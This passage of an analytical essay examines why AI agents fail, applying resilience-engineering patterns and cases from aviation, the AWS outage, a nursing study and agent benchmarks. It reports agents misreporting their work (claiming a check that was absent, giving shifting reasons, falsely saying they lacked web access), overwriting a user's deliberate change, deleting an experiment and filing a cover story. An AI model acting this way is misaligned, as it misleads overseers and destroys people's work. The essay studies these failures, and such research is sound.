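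Human groups left more apples and trees than the agents, which tended to strip everything before the 250th step. Talking made little difference to how much people left. It helped the agents preserve more, but still less than people did. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then ran a game for people only that was four times as long and had slower regrowth, and about 60% of the trees survived.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and it played from written descriptions of a scene that people could see. The study also didn't test an agent alone in the orchard. If an agent takes the last apple even when it has no rivals, it has misunderstood the game, and the failure is incompetence rather than working at cross-purposes.

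Another possibility is that nobody could have preserved the resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that overuse a shared energy supply, checks this by calculating whether a single planner could have sustained the supply. It also cites GovSim, an earlier set of simulations in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource.

### When one agent is the better choice

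One agent is usually a better choice than a team when it can handle the whole job and the parts depend closely on each other. Xue and colleagues let a lead agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 choose its team size for each of 104 programming tasks. It chose a single worker for 39, including all 26 that the benchmark rates easy. On those 39 tasks, one worker scored 0.82 in an average of 403 seconds, while a team of three took 749 seconds to reach the same score. In another test, with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent did best on easy tasks and a team with enforced agreements did best on hard ones.

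Dividing work among agents uses extra tokens as well as extra time. Xue and colleagues estimate that agents in teams with free messages used 27% of their tokens exploring what another agent had already explored, and 22% redoing work after incompatible decisions. A language model labelled the agents' steps, so these figures are approximate.

Combining the agents' work also takes time. In CooperBench's full set of tests, the lead agent typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after its partner had finished. The median time per task divided by the success rate, a rough measure of time per success, was about seven minutes for one agent, for a pair with shared Git and for a team with a lead. The pair and the team therefore saved almost no time, although each used two agents.

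CooperBench found, however, that when two tasks were unrelated, two agents finished them in about half the time one agent needed to do both, and both features still worked.

Sometimes a single agent can't handle all the requests, because they come from people who don't know about each other. Taking turns is then the best-supported arrangement for two agents, since it recovered most of the lost success in Mediratta and colleagues' tests with little overhead. But it doesn't scale, because with a hundred agents working in the same code, the last would have to wait for the other 99.

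## People and automated systems that undo each other's work

People and machines can also work at cross-purposes. For example, a pilot may pull an aircraft's nose up while software pushes it down, or a programmer may fix a file that an agent is about to overwrite. This happens under the same conditions as it does between two AI agents. The oldest evidence comes from aviation.

### Eighteen abnormal flights

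After an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (1996), examined how crews and automated systems affect each other. Rayo and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of eighteen incidents and accidents. They used process tracing to reconstruct each event step by step, focusing on the automation. They tracked mismatches between what the machines did, what the crew did and the aircraft's actual situation, from how they developed to how they were resolved.

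Woods presented the results in his 2025 talk. Three of them bear directly on cross-purposes:

- Automated systems can constrain, counteract or overrule a crew that is trying to fix a worsening situation.
- One automated system can hide the fact that another is misbehaving or wrongly set up.
- When one system compensates for another's misbehaviour, it can bring the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.

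In the third finding, working at cross-purposes leads to decompensation. By compensating well, the system takes away time and control that the crew will need later. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, built an experiment around a similar problem. Its scenario used the fuel system of an Airbus A330, which normally needs almost no crew input, and included automation failures arranged to obscure a more serious fault.

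Crews also could not always tell which person or system had authority over which function. Some changes in the automation's configuration were hidden or poorly communicated, and trouble managing the automation led to large, late transfers of control. Crews resolved many of these problems by reconfiguring the automation, for example by changing which systems were active. Woods doesn't name the eighteen cases or say how they were chosen, and a set of abnormal flights can't show how often automation hinders crews on ordinary ones.

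In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots pulled the nose back up, but the sensor reading was still wrong, so the software pushed the nose down again. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) describes how the automation kept pushing despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it. The pilots and the software were both acting to keep the aircraft flying, so the case fits cross-purposes.

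The machine has the advantage in a contest like this. Suppose the software lowers the nose by 3 units with each push, and the pilots raise it by 2 before the next one. After ten rounds the nose is 10 units lower, although the pilots responded correctly every time. If they recover all 3 units, they stay level only as long as they never miss a round, and they have little attention left for finding the cause. They can end the contest by disabling the software, but not by pulling harder. To disable it they must know it is there, and the pilots in the first crash did not.

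KUNC's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011) describes an alert about an A330 that climbed on its own regardless of what the pilot did, and adds that voluntary reports of this kind can't be used to determine how common automation errors are. Flying by hand isn't a safe default either, since safety auditors who watched normal flights saw manual flying errors on one in four of them.

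### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, part of AWS failed for more than 14 hours after one automated process deleted what another had just put in place. Both processes were conventional programs that follow fixed rules, not language models. The case is useful because AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events in unusual detail.

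DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, and gets back the numeric addresses of working machines. AWS changes these addresses constantly. A program called the Planner writes plans that specify which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies run independently so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

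1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest one everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its own old one. Its check had passed at the start, but by now the answer was out of date.
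5. The clean-up then deleted this old plan, which was the one in force. Every address for the main entry disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. Amazon's written account describes a race between two Enactors, but Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later described a race among three, according to a summary of his talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

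Each step followed a sensible rule, such as retrying after a delay or deleting old plans. But deleting very old plans was safe only if none were in use, and the delayed Enactor had put one into use. Running the Enactors independently protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also let one Enactor undo another's work.

Engineers had to do the repairs that the automation could not.

| Pacific time, 20 October | State of the automation | What engineers did |
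|---|---|---|
| 12:38 a.m. | No Enactor can apply a plan | Identify DNS as the source of the outage |
| 2:25 a.m. | Still unable to repair itself | Finish restoring the DNS information |
| 4:14 a.m. | The program that manages physical servers is overwhelmed | Limit incoming work and restart selected machines |
| 9:36 a.m. | Health checks keep removing equipment that works | Switch off automatic failover |
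| 2:09 p.m. | New servers start normally again | Switch automatic failover back on |

The original fault lasted about two and a half hours, and its consequences prolonged the outage by another twelve. The program that manages physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew its lease, a temporary claim, on each server. By the time DynamoDB returned, many leases had expired. The program tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue.

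Suppose such a program handles 100 requests a minute and a request expires after ten minutes. It can process a queue of 1,000 in time. With 5,000 waiting, most requests will expire before it reaches them and return to the queue, so it works at full speed but makes no progress. Adding retries makes this worse. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before finding that clearing the queues worked.

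A few hours later, engineers trying to restore capacity came into direct conflict with automation that was removing it. AWS spreads traffic across machines and tests them regularly, removing any that fail. During the recovery, new machines entered service before their network settings had reached them, so some failed the tests although nothing was wrong with them. The system repeatedly removed these machines and returned them when they passed. This extra work slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Like the flight crews, the engineers had to change which automated systems were running, and they restored capacity by switching the failover off.

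Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one traffic system can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit leaves people some capacity to work with when the automation is wrong, though it doesn't prevent the error itself.

### When a person and an agent edit the same file

A coding agent can fail in the same way as the delayed Enactor. It reads a file, spends several minutes reasoning and running tests, then writes its new version. If the user has edited the file in the meantime, the agent may overwrite the edit without having seen it.

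The risk grows with the delay. If a user's edits arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per minute, and *t* minutes pass between the agent's reading and writing, then

P(the agent's copy is out of date) = 1 − e^(−rt)

If a user edits the file every 20 minutes on average, the chance of at least one edit is 5% within one minute, 22% within five and 63% within 20. Agents that work longer without interruption are therefore more exposed to such edits, even if they are more capable.

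The remedy is for the harness to compare the file, at the moment of writing, with the version the agent read. If they differ, the harness refuses the change and the agent has to read the file again. This protects against accidental overwriting, but it doesn't help when the agent has seen the user's edit and thinks it is wrong.

A user and an agent can undo each other's good work. Suppose a user raises a program's time limit for a supplier's server from 30 to 60 seconds because that server is slow on Mondays. The user then asks an agent to make the pages load faster. The agent finds the longer limit, assumes it is a mistake and sets it back to 30. The tests pass, but on Monday the orders fail. The user has no time to review the agent's changes and reverts all of them, including a sound, unrelated repair to the page.

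This is a case of working at cross-purposes because the agent's change served the request and nobody had told the agent what the longer time limit was for. If the user had told it to leave the limit alone, the change would have been a simpler failure to follow instructions.

There seems to be no good public count of how often agents reverse their users' deliberate changes, or how often users discard agents' sound changes. A count from software logs would be hard to interpret, because a programmer who deletes an agent's code an hour later may be correcting it or may have changed their mind about the feature.

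The closest measurements are of agents overwriting other agents' work, as in the hand-offs that Mediratta and colleagues studied. Those agents mistook each other's edits for failed attempts at the requests they had been given, and an agent could make the same mistake with a user's edits. But the tests used requests designed to conflict, and no user was present to object, so the rate of overwriting in them is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work.

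The closest documented case to an agent destroying a person's work is the deleted experiment in the audit by Rahman and colleagues. But it happened in a benchmark, and the agent wasn't reversing anyone's decision about the files.

### People who undo sound work

A reviewer who checks an agent's changes will catch some bad ones and reject some good ones. If the agent is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer rejects a share *d* of its bad changes and a share *f* of its good ones, the share of changes that end well is

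a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

This counts a rejected bad change as a good ending. With *d* at 80% and *f* at 5%:

| Agent's changes that are right | End well without review | End well with review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 93.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 99% | 94.9% |

When more than about 94% of changes are correct, this reviewer undoes more good work than bad because there are fewer mistakes to catch, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. Review may still be worthwhile, because one bad change to a payment system can do more harm than fifty needless rejections. It would then make sense to review payment code closely and let harmless changes through.

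People may also make the opposite error of accepting work they should have rejected. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at ten patients' records and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

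Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate estimates improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. A drop that large presumably means that the participants were more concerned about stable patients than about those in danger. The notes hardly helped, even when they listed data that contradicted the estimate. Rayo said that the estimate, shown as a solid red bar, overrode everything else.

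The AI in this test only gave advice, so nobody's work was undone. But the result weakens a common defence of AI agents, that a person will step in when the agent is wrong. The participants could see the evidence and had the authority to disagree, but many still followed the AI's advice. Most were students, who may have been more willing than experienced nurses to trust it.

### Seeing what an agent will do next

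One of several ways Woods proposes to reduce the conflict is the What's Next Diagram, which shows what each automated system is about to do, given everything else that is going on. Where an ordinary status display shows pilots that the software has just pushed the nose down, this diagram would show that the software will push again in five seconds unless they disconnect it. For a coding agent, the diagram might list the files the agent expects to change in the next ten minutes and mark the ones the user has open.

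The idea is at an early stage. Woods has an online demonstration and some custom-made examples, but he says no tools yet exist for building the diagrams in large systems. They may also be harder to build for AI agents than for aircraft. The rules that set off the 737 MAX software were fixed, so an engineer could have worked out its next move. A language model's next move depends on the last result, so a list of files it made ten minutes ago may be out of date. The harness could require the agent to announce any change to the list before acting on it, which would make the forecast more reliable but would also cause more interruptions.

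Aviation researchers have worked on the same need for longer. Sherry and Donnelly (2019), in *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, address the layers of automated functions that airliners have accumulated. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) lists what a crew should know about an autopilot, including its current targets, whether it is nearing a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. According to the article, crews need this information even when the automation performs exactly as designed, because accidents happen then too.

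Jalaeian and colleagues offer fourteen design rules for machines that share work with people. Several address conflict directly by requiring that people can take full control, that the machine makes its current mode clear, and that its next actions are reasonably predictable. Another is that the machine should be no more assertive than the job needs. They rank seven levels of assertiveness, from displaying nothing, through making recommendations, to taking over and acting without asking. An agent that suggests restoring the 30-second time limit is in the middle of this scale and gives the user a chance to explain about Mondays, while one that restores it without asking is at the top.

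The rule about people taking full control is harder to satisfy than it looks, because they need the time and the ability to do the work themselves. A programmer who supervises ten agents has the authority to override each one but may not be able to follow what any of them is doing.

The rules come from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of feedback, in which 21 practitioners used them to assess various designs. That process can make rules clear and usable, but it doesn't show whether systems that follow them fail less often. Jalaeian and colleagues say this still needs testing.

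### Testing the pair under disruption

The other main proposal is joint activity testing, which measures people and machines together while events disrupt their work, and whether they can resume afterwards while some effects of the disruption remain. The nursing study is the largest example, as most of the Ohio State group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, calls the approach promising but "not yet definitive".

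The nursing study shows that the test can find a problem. Measuring the AI's accuracy alone would not have revealed that its worst errors would mislead the participants, or that the notes would fail to prevent this. The study does not show whether organisations that run such tests go on to have fewer accidents. Woods helped to develop the method and is one of the study's three authors, so results from other groups would be stronger evidence.

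A version for coding agents would be fairly easy to run. Each programmer would work on a program with one agent and, partway through, receive a new requirement that affects code the agent is changing. The experimenters would record how many of each side's sound changes remained at the end and how long the pair took to get back to work. Some agents would see the reason for each of the programmer's edits, while others would see only the edits. If agents reverse fewer edits when they know the reasons, missing information is causing part of the conflict. The same experiment could test Woods's display by giving some programmers a list of the agent's next actions.

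### From the cockpit to the coding agent

Hidden activity is a problem with AI agents in almost the same way as in aviation. A user writing an email doesn't know what an agent is changing in another window, just as a crew doesn't know about an autopilot's unannounced corrections. Unclear authority is also a problem, and may be worse in offices than on a flight deck, which has a captain and written procedures for who controls what. An agent in a shared project may take requests from several people, and a user who approves its plan may not realise that the plan includes reversing a colleague's decision.

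Users of AI agents are usually under less time pressure than pilots. Pilots may have seconds to respond, while a programmer whose work is under version control can usually recover yesterday's file, so many conflicts between users and agents are easy to repair. Version control can't undo an email that the agent has sent or a payment it has made, so those actions deserve the kind of protection that cockpits need.

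The largest difference is that an agent can explain itself, whereas the 737 MAX software could not tell the pilots why it was pushing the nose down. If an agent says it shortened the time limit because 60 seconds looked like a mistake, the user can correct it in one sentence. But the agent's explanation may be false. In CooperBench, an agent reported adding a check that the merged code did not contain, and in MIRAGE-Bench, one gave a series of different reasons for the same useless click. Even an accurate explanation may not help much, since in the nursing study relevant information had little effect once people had seen a confident recommendation.

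A harness can avoid some of this by taking the facts from version control, which records who last changed each line, rather than from the agent's account. Before the agent's work is merged, the harness can list every line that a person wrote and the agent changed or removed, and ask the agent only for its reasons. A false reason could still mislead the user, but the agent couldn't leave the time limit off the list.

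## Whether the three patterns explain failures of AI agents

A case that the three patterns explain agents' failures, and don't just describe them, needs four premises:

1. Systems that adapt with finite resources in a changing world are prone to decompensate, work at cross-purposes and get stuck.
2. AI agents are such systems.
3. The failures seen in agents share the patterns' defining features, and not only their look.
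4. Naming the pattern tells people something useful, such as which remedy will work.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. If only the last two are true, the patterns are a useful way to classify failures, but Woods's theory doesn't explain them. If only the first two are true, we should expect agents to fail in these ways, but they may usually fail in some simpler way first.

### Do finite resources and change produce these failures?

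Woods holds a strong form of the first premise. The abstract of his talk to control engineers, IEEE CSS's *Conference Plenary Lecture*, presents it as a fundamental discovery that all adaptive systems at all scales must have graceful extensibility. It applies the discovery to biological, cognitive and human systems.

His own name for the theory's ten statements, proto-theorems, is more modest, since a theorem must follow from its assumptions. Finite resources and continuing change do imply that an event will sooner or later exceed what the system can handle, but they don't imply decompensation. The controller in the worked example collapsed suddenly only because each error reduced its capacity. Working at cross-purposes likewise requires parts with separate tasks, and getting stuck requires a system that carries over habits or beliefs from the past. How a system fails therefore depends on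 further facts about it, which someone has to establish for AI agents.

*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) was the first attempt to test the theory. It applied the theory to the V250, a high-speed train that the Dutch and Belgian railways bought to run between Amsterdam and Brussels. The manufacturer delivered it five years late. Service began on 9 December 2012, and the operators withdrew every train on 17 January 2013, after one lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down.

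The researchers broke the ten proto-theorems into 24 sub-patterns and looked for each in reports, videos and internal memos. They found 21, including all three failure patterns. The organisations found and carried out solutions more slowly than problems multiplied, which the researchers counted as decompensation. The parties had not aligned their fallback plans, and the main contractor did not share everything it knew about defects, so they worked at cross-purposes. They also got stuck, putting less effort into alternatives to the faulty train and covering design faults with workarounds that kept failing.

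The score of 21 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moerman and colleagues chose the V250 as an example of failure. Many of the sub-patterns, such as the idea that every viewpoint hides something, would probably fit a successful project too. If each sub-pattern occurs in 80% of large projects, whether they succeed or fail, a researcher should expect to find about 19 of the 24 in any such project. Coding a successful train introduction with the same list would show which patterns are associated with failure. Moerman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no rival theory and that a single researcher did all the coding, which leaves room for confirmation bias.

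The mismatches matter more than their number suggests because they involve the ideas the theory uses to explain why the patterns occur. Moerman and colleagues did not find that people on the project recognised capacity for manoeuvre as such, treated risk as a matter of how much of it was left, or distinguished capacity for ordinary days from capacity near the limit. They call the first mismatch understandable, since capacity for manoeuvre "currently lacks measurability", yet they also recorded that early technical and organisational problems had exhausted it. They recorded a match for another sub-pattern, that every unit risks saturation, but noted that their evidence reflected traditional risk management and not saturation as Woods defines it. The study is reasonable evidence that all three patterns can occur in one large project, but it does little to show that the theory explains them.

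AI agents could provide a better test, because an experimenter can run the same agent many times. The household-robot study, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, already measures graceful extensibility, but it defines the term as a graceful, predictable decline when stress exceeds a system's capacity. Woods means that the system extends its capacity to handle the event. A robot that slows down smoothly and stops would do well by the study's definition and badly by Woods's.

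Its stress capacity also describes a system across many runs, while capacity for manoeuvre is what one system has left at one moment. An experimenter could get closer to measuring capacity for manoeuvre by copying a run at step 50, which nobody can do with a railway, and giving the copies faults of increasing size. The largest fault that most copies survive would be a measure of the remaining capacity, and repeating the test at step 100 would show whether it had shrunk.

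### What does the adapting?

An AI agent can be an adaptive system even though its model's weights normally stay fixed during a run. The definition requires only that a system change its behaviour to reach its goal, as an agent does when it finds its Python tool missing and starts Python from the shell.

*Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post about Woods's theory, quotes his more demanding requirement that any such theory explain how a unit at any scale can adjust how it adapts. A thermostat responds to the cold but can't detect that its way of responding has stopped working. An agent can sometimes detect this and adjust within a run, for example by noting that a tool is unreliable and double-checking its results from then on. If the harness discards the note when the run ends, the next run starts with the old behavior, and a developer has to change it.

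| Unit | What it can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Its response to the text it receives | One response |
| The agent (model and harness) | Its plan, methods and notes | One run, or longer if the harness saves the notes |
| The agent with its users and developers | Prompts, tools, limits and weights | Until someone changes them again |

There is good evidence for including the harness. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 16,758 coding trajectories from seven models, all since superseded, in up to three harnesses. It sorts failed runs by the step at which the agent failed: finding the right files, finding the right functions, editing the right place, or getting the fix right. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrong fixes in the right place made up 67% of failures with a harness that had special tools for viewing and editing code, but 40%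 with one that offered only a command line. For GPT-5, the share was 68% with both. So the harness can change where one model fails while making almost no difference to another.

Agents also misjudge their own capacity, as the theory predicts for adaptive units. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. Because its built-in browser was switched off, one agent reported that it had no web access, though it could have fetched pages through its shell. Such false reports spread because the other agents accept them and nobody tries again.

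Including the users and developers in the system makes the second premise easy to accept, because a company of engineers adapts. But it also weakens the argument, because the trajectory of a failed run is evidence about the agent, not the company. Suppose developers respond to every complaint about unfinished tasks by raising the step limit. Complaints stay low until the runs cost more than customers will pay, and the product fails. The developers have decompensated, even though every agent run may have gone well.

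Woods could reply that units contain other units, and that his theory expects the patterns at every level. That's fair, but then every diagnosis has to name a unit that both adapts and shows the pattern. For most of the evidence on AI agents, the natural choice is the model with its harness during one run, because that is the smallest unit that can change its methods and leave a record of the change.

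### Viewpoint and hindsight

Woods and Branlat admit that what counts as maladaptive depends on viewpoint. The harm done by the full hospital ward, for example, is visible only from the emergency department.

The difficulty grows when agents serve different people. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, an agent dealing with a security incident has private instructions to leave out a name and give a cover story, while another agent holds the only evidence of the truth. If the first agent files the cover story, it has failed from most points of view but has done what its own side asked. Calling this working at cross-purposes assumes a shared goal that may not exist. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judge each agent against its own side's instructions and the rules of the exchange. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates agents "failing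 incompetently", because they are unreliable, from those that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals strategically. Agents at cross-purposes fit neither category, because they are competent and want the same result.

Specifying the goal before reading the trajectory removes most of this problem. In the renamed invoice field case, everyone involved wants a program that adds up the invoices, so they would all count the broken total as a failure.

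Hindsight is a harder problem, because a label that depends on how a run ended can't explain why it ended that way. Suppose an agent tries twelve corrections to one function and none works. People will call the agent persistent if the thirteenth works and stuck if the run ends first, even though the first twelve attempts are the same in both cases.

One safeguard against hindsight bias is to cut trajectories off partway, mix failures with successes and have people label them without knowing the outcomes. If they label 40% of the eventual failures and 35% of the eventual successes as stuck, the label barely distinguishes the two. Almost none of the evidence on agents comes from such a test. Some cases of working at cross-purposes are still convincing, because independent tests show that each agent's code worked until it was merged. Agents that write that they are going in circles and then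 carry on are also fairly clear cases of getting stuck. Hindsight bias is most likely to affect the decompensation label, since any quiet stretch before a failure can look like hidden strain.

### Agents that destroy their own fixes

Coherence Collapse is a hard case for the third premise because its name and description both suggest decompensation. Kim, Wang and colleagues studied 914 failed runs in which agents edited the right functions but still produced a wrong fix. The runs came from one harness, SWE-Agent, working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python software. Kim and colleagues report that in 39.7% of these runs, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own progress.

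The paper divides these runs into two kinds. In "confused thrashing" (266 runs), the agent edits the right file at least three times without making progress. In "near-correct corrupted" (97 runs), it produces something close to the reference fix and then spoils it. In five of the 97, the agent had produced exactly the reference fix before destroying it.

A fixed rule assigned the labels based on how much of the reference fix the agent's edits reproduced and how often it edited the file. Kim and colleagues describe thrashing as edits that don't survive in the final version, but the rule doesn't measure whether edits survive. An agent that built a wrong fix in three careful stages, and kept all three, could also be labelled as thrashing. A second person labelled 100 runs without seeing the rule's results, and their broad category matched the rule's in 90. The person labelled the other ten as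 Coherence Collapse when the rule did not, so the rule may also miss cases.

Coherence Collapse made up 32.3% of 455 such failures on a second benchmark, which covers four programming languages. The study calls it the largest group there too, although plain logic errors were slightly more common in its own figures, at 33.9%.

Thrashing rises from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. A rule that counts edits would produce some of this rise even if agents did not become exhausted, because longer runs leave more time for edits. If an agent edits the relevant file at random, once every 12 steps on average, it will make three or more edits in 23% of 20-step runs and 88% of 60-step runs. Kim and colleagues also point out that agents probably run longer because they are thrashing.

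In one thrashing run, GPT-5 had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, interprets two-digit years. It edited the right passage twice without finding the right logic. It then tried two more replacements, which failed because its earlier edits had removed the text to be replaced. Its final patch changed an unrelated file.

This run has one feature of decompensation, since the agent's own changes made later changes harder. But nothing worked in the meantime, so no period of good results hid the strain. The run fits getting stuck only briefly, when the agent acted twice on an outdated picture of the file. It then changed course, and its worst decision may have been to give up on the right place. Other thrashing runs may fit getting stuck better, if the agent kept trying versions of one failed idea. In still others, the task was probably too hard for the model. Counting edits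 doesn't distinguish these cases, so thrashing as a category doesn't match any one pattern.

Spoiled fixes, by contrast, make up 10% to 11% of failures whether runs are short or long, and the agent typically spoiled its work within a few steps (the median was six). Kim and colleagues conclude that longer runs don't make corruption more likely. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the figures cover only failed runs, and an agent could also spoil a fix, notice and restore it. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the agents were running out of any resource.

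In the clearest case, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from applying a length check to text fields with no maximum length. At turn 34 it wrote exactly the reference fix, which passes all the tests. Fourteen steps later it made the same change again by replacing a larger block of text, and deleted a line that the program needed. Its final submission contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

None of the three patterns describes this run well. Decompensation doesn't fit because the agent had no growing problem to hold off. The agent was also working alone, so it could be at cross-purposes only if its earlier self at turn 34 and its later self count as two parts of a system, and then any change of mind would qualify. Getting stuck comes closest, because the agent went on repairing something it had already repaired. But that pattern requires evidence that the behaviour no longer works, and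 here it had just worked. The run has more in common with the set-loss error in card sorting, in which a player stops following the right rule after finding it. It may be a fourth way for adaptive systems to fail, or just a slip, like losing a line when retyping a paragraph.

Some of the 97 runs may not involve destroyed progress. Only 30 contained an exact or near copy of the reference fix. In one of the study's examples, the fix for a plotting library has two parts, a changed import and a changed type check. GPT-5 got the import right at turn 48 and the type check slightly wrong at turn 70. Kim and colleagues say the import alone would have been enough, but the reference fix changes both lines, and without the new type check the code would still have used a name it no longer imported. The agent seems to have done half the fix correctly and made a mistake in the other half.

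### Does the pattern point to the remedy?

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies for Coherence Collapse, one of which is a checkpoint. The harness freezes an edit as soon as it passes the tests, so the agent can't ruin it later. They extracted the five exact fixes from the failed runs and submitted them to the benchmark, and all five passed.

The edits were bound to pass the tests because they were identical to the reference fix. Nobody reran an agent with a checkpoint. A working checkpoint would need a test that detects the repair. The benchmark has such tests because it was built from bugs that people had already fixed, but in ordinary work a bug often survives because no test catches it. The existing tests then pass both before and after the repair, so a checkpoint that relied on them could preserve a wrong edit as easily as a right one. Saving a copy after each edit is safer, but somebody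 still has to choose the right copy.

The 914 failures came from 3,500 runs (seven models on 500 tasks). Even if a checkpoint rescued all 30 runs with an exact or near copy of the reference fix, the average success rate would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points.

The other remedy uses agreement between models. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had also opened on the same task, the harness sent it a message saying the file was relevant. GPT-5's success rate rose from 66% to 69%. With the messages, it solved 39 tasks it had failed without them and failed 24 it had solved. If the messages made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the gain could be luck. About half the files that met the agreement rule weren't part of the reference fix, which may explain some of the losses. Messages based on the reference fix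 raised success by 4.6 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Messages about which file matters are an odd remedy for Coherence Collapse, since by definition these agents had already edited the right functions. The messages might have kept the agent in the two-digit-year case from wandering off, and breaking down the 39 new successes by type of earlier failure would show whether this happened often. But even with perfect information about the files, GPT-5 still failed most of the tasks it had failed before.

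People could have thought of either remedy without Woods's theory. Anyone who reads that an agent overwrote a correct fix will think of saving the fix. The fourth premise holds only if naming the pattern helps people choose between remedies that would otherwise look equally sensible.

In the small CooperBench experiment, runnable checks helped only where agents often broke each other's work. A diagnosis of cross-purposes therefore predicted where the checks would help, but the gain was three tasks, which could easily be chance.

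A proper test would stop runs partway, have people label each one as stuck or decompensating, and randomly split each group in two. One half would go to a fresh agent with a short summary of what had failed, and the runs in the other half would have some of their accumulated errors cleared up. Suppose a fresh agent rescues 40% of stuck runs and 15% of decompensating ones, and clearing up errors rescues 40% of decompensating runs and 15% of stuck ones. With equal numbers of both kinds, choosing the remedy by label would rescue 40% of runs, while giving every run the same remedy would rescue about 28%. If each remedy worked equally well for both kinds, engineers could ignore the labels when choosing one.

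### A list built from recorded failures

Woods and Branlat drew their patterns from hospitals, fires and spacecraft, and other people later applied them to AI. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of 2025 is instead based on failures of AI agents. It covers seven systems for running teams of agents, studied on more than 200 tasks, and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in how the system was specified or designed, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Six human experts annotated the runs, and their agreement was high.

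This approach has a practical advantage because a reader can usually tell from the record whether an agent checked a result before passing it on. To identify decompensation, a reader has to infer it from a whole run, and can do so only if the record shows how hard the agent was working.

MAST is a list of failure types built from one set of failures, and it may not fit others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to three cases in which teams of agents made forecasts. In one, pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right, and in another, later agents didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Both clearly matched types in MAST. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, and no single type fitted. Working at cross-purposes isn't an obvious fit either, because no agent's work damaged another's.

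MAST fits even less well when the agents in a team serve different people. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that it concentrates on cooperative agents and so overlooks misrepresentation, leaks of private information and the question of who was responsible. They propose 20 failure types of their own. In one, a lead agent submits its report before the other agents have answered, which happens more often in larger teams. In another, an agent states that a document was "not provided" when an agent it never contacted has it. No agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against its source.

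The three patterns don't explain most of these failures. A team of agents that never checks its facts has the same weakness at the first step as at the last, so it hasn't run out of capacity to adapt (decompensation) or kept using an approach that has become outdated (getting stuck). A leak of private information needn't involve any of the patterns. MAST also covers faulty instructions, which can make a run fail before the agent has adapted to anything.

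MAST mainly leaves out the history of a failure. Two teams might each send a client a report full of errors. The first team never had a checker. The second had one that caught every error for weeks, but the work kept growing, repairs used more and more of the checker's budget, and one day the budget ran out and the checker let everything through. Both reports went out unchecked, so both would get the same MAST label. But the first team needs a checker, while the second needs more capacity, or a warning when repairs start to take up most of the budget.

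The patterns also apply where MAST doesn't, such as to one agent working alone or to the engineers who maintain it, and they are less specific as a result. Knowing that the second team decompensated helps in planning its budget, but an engineer who has to correct the report still needs to know which checks the team skipped.
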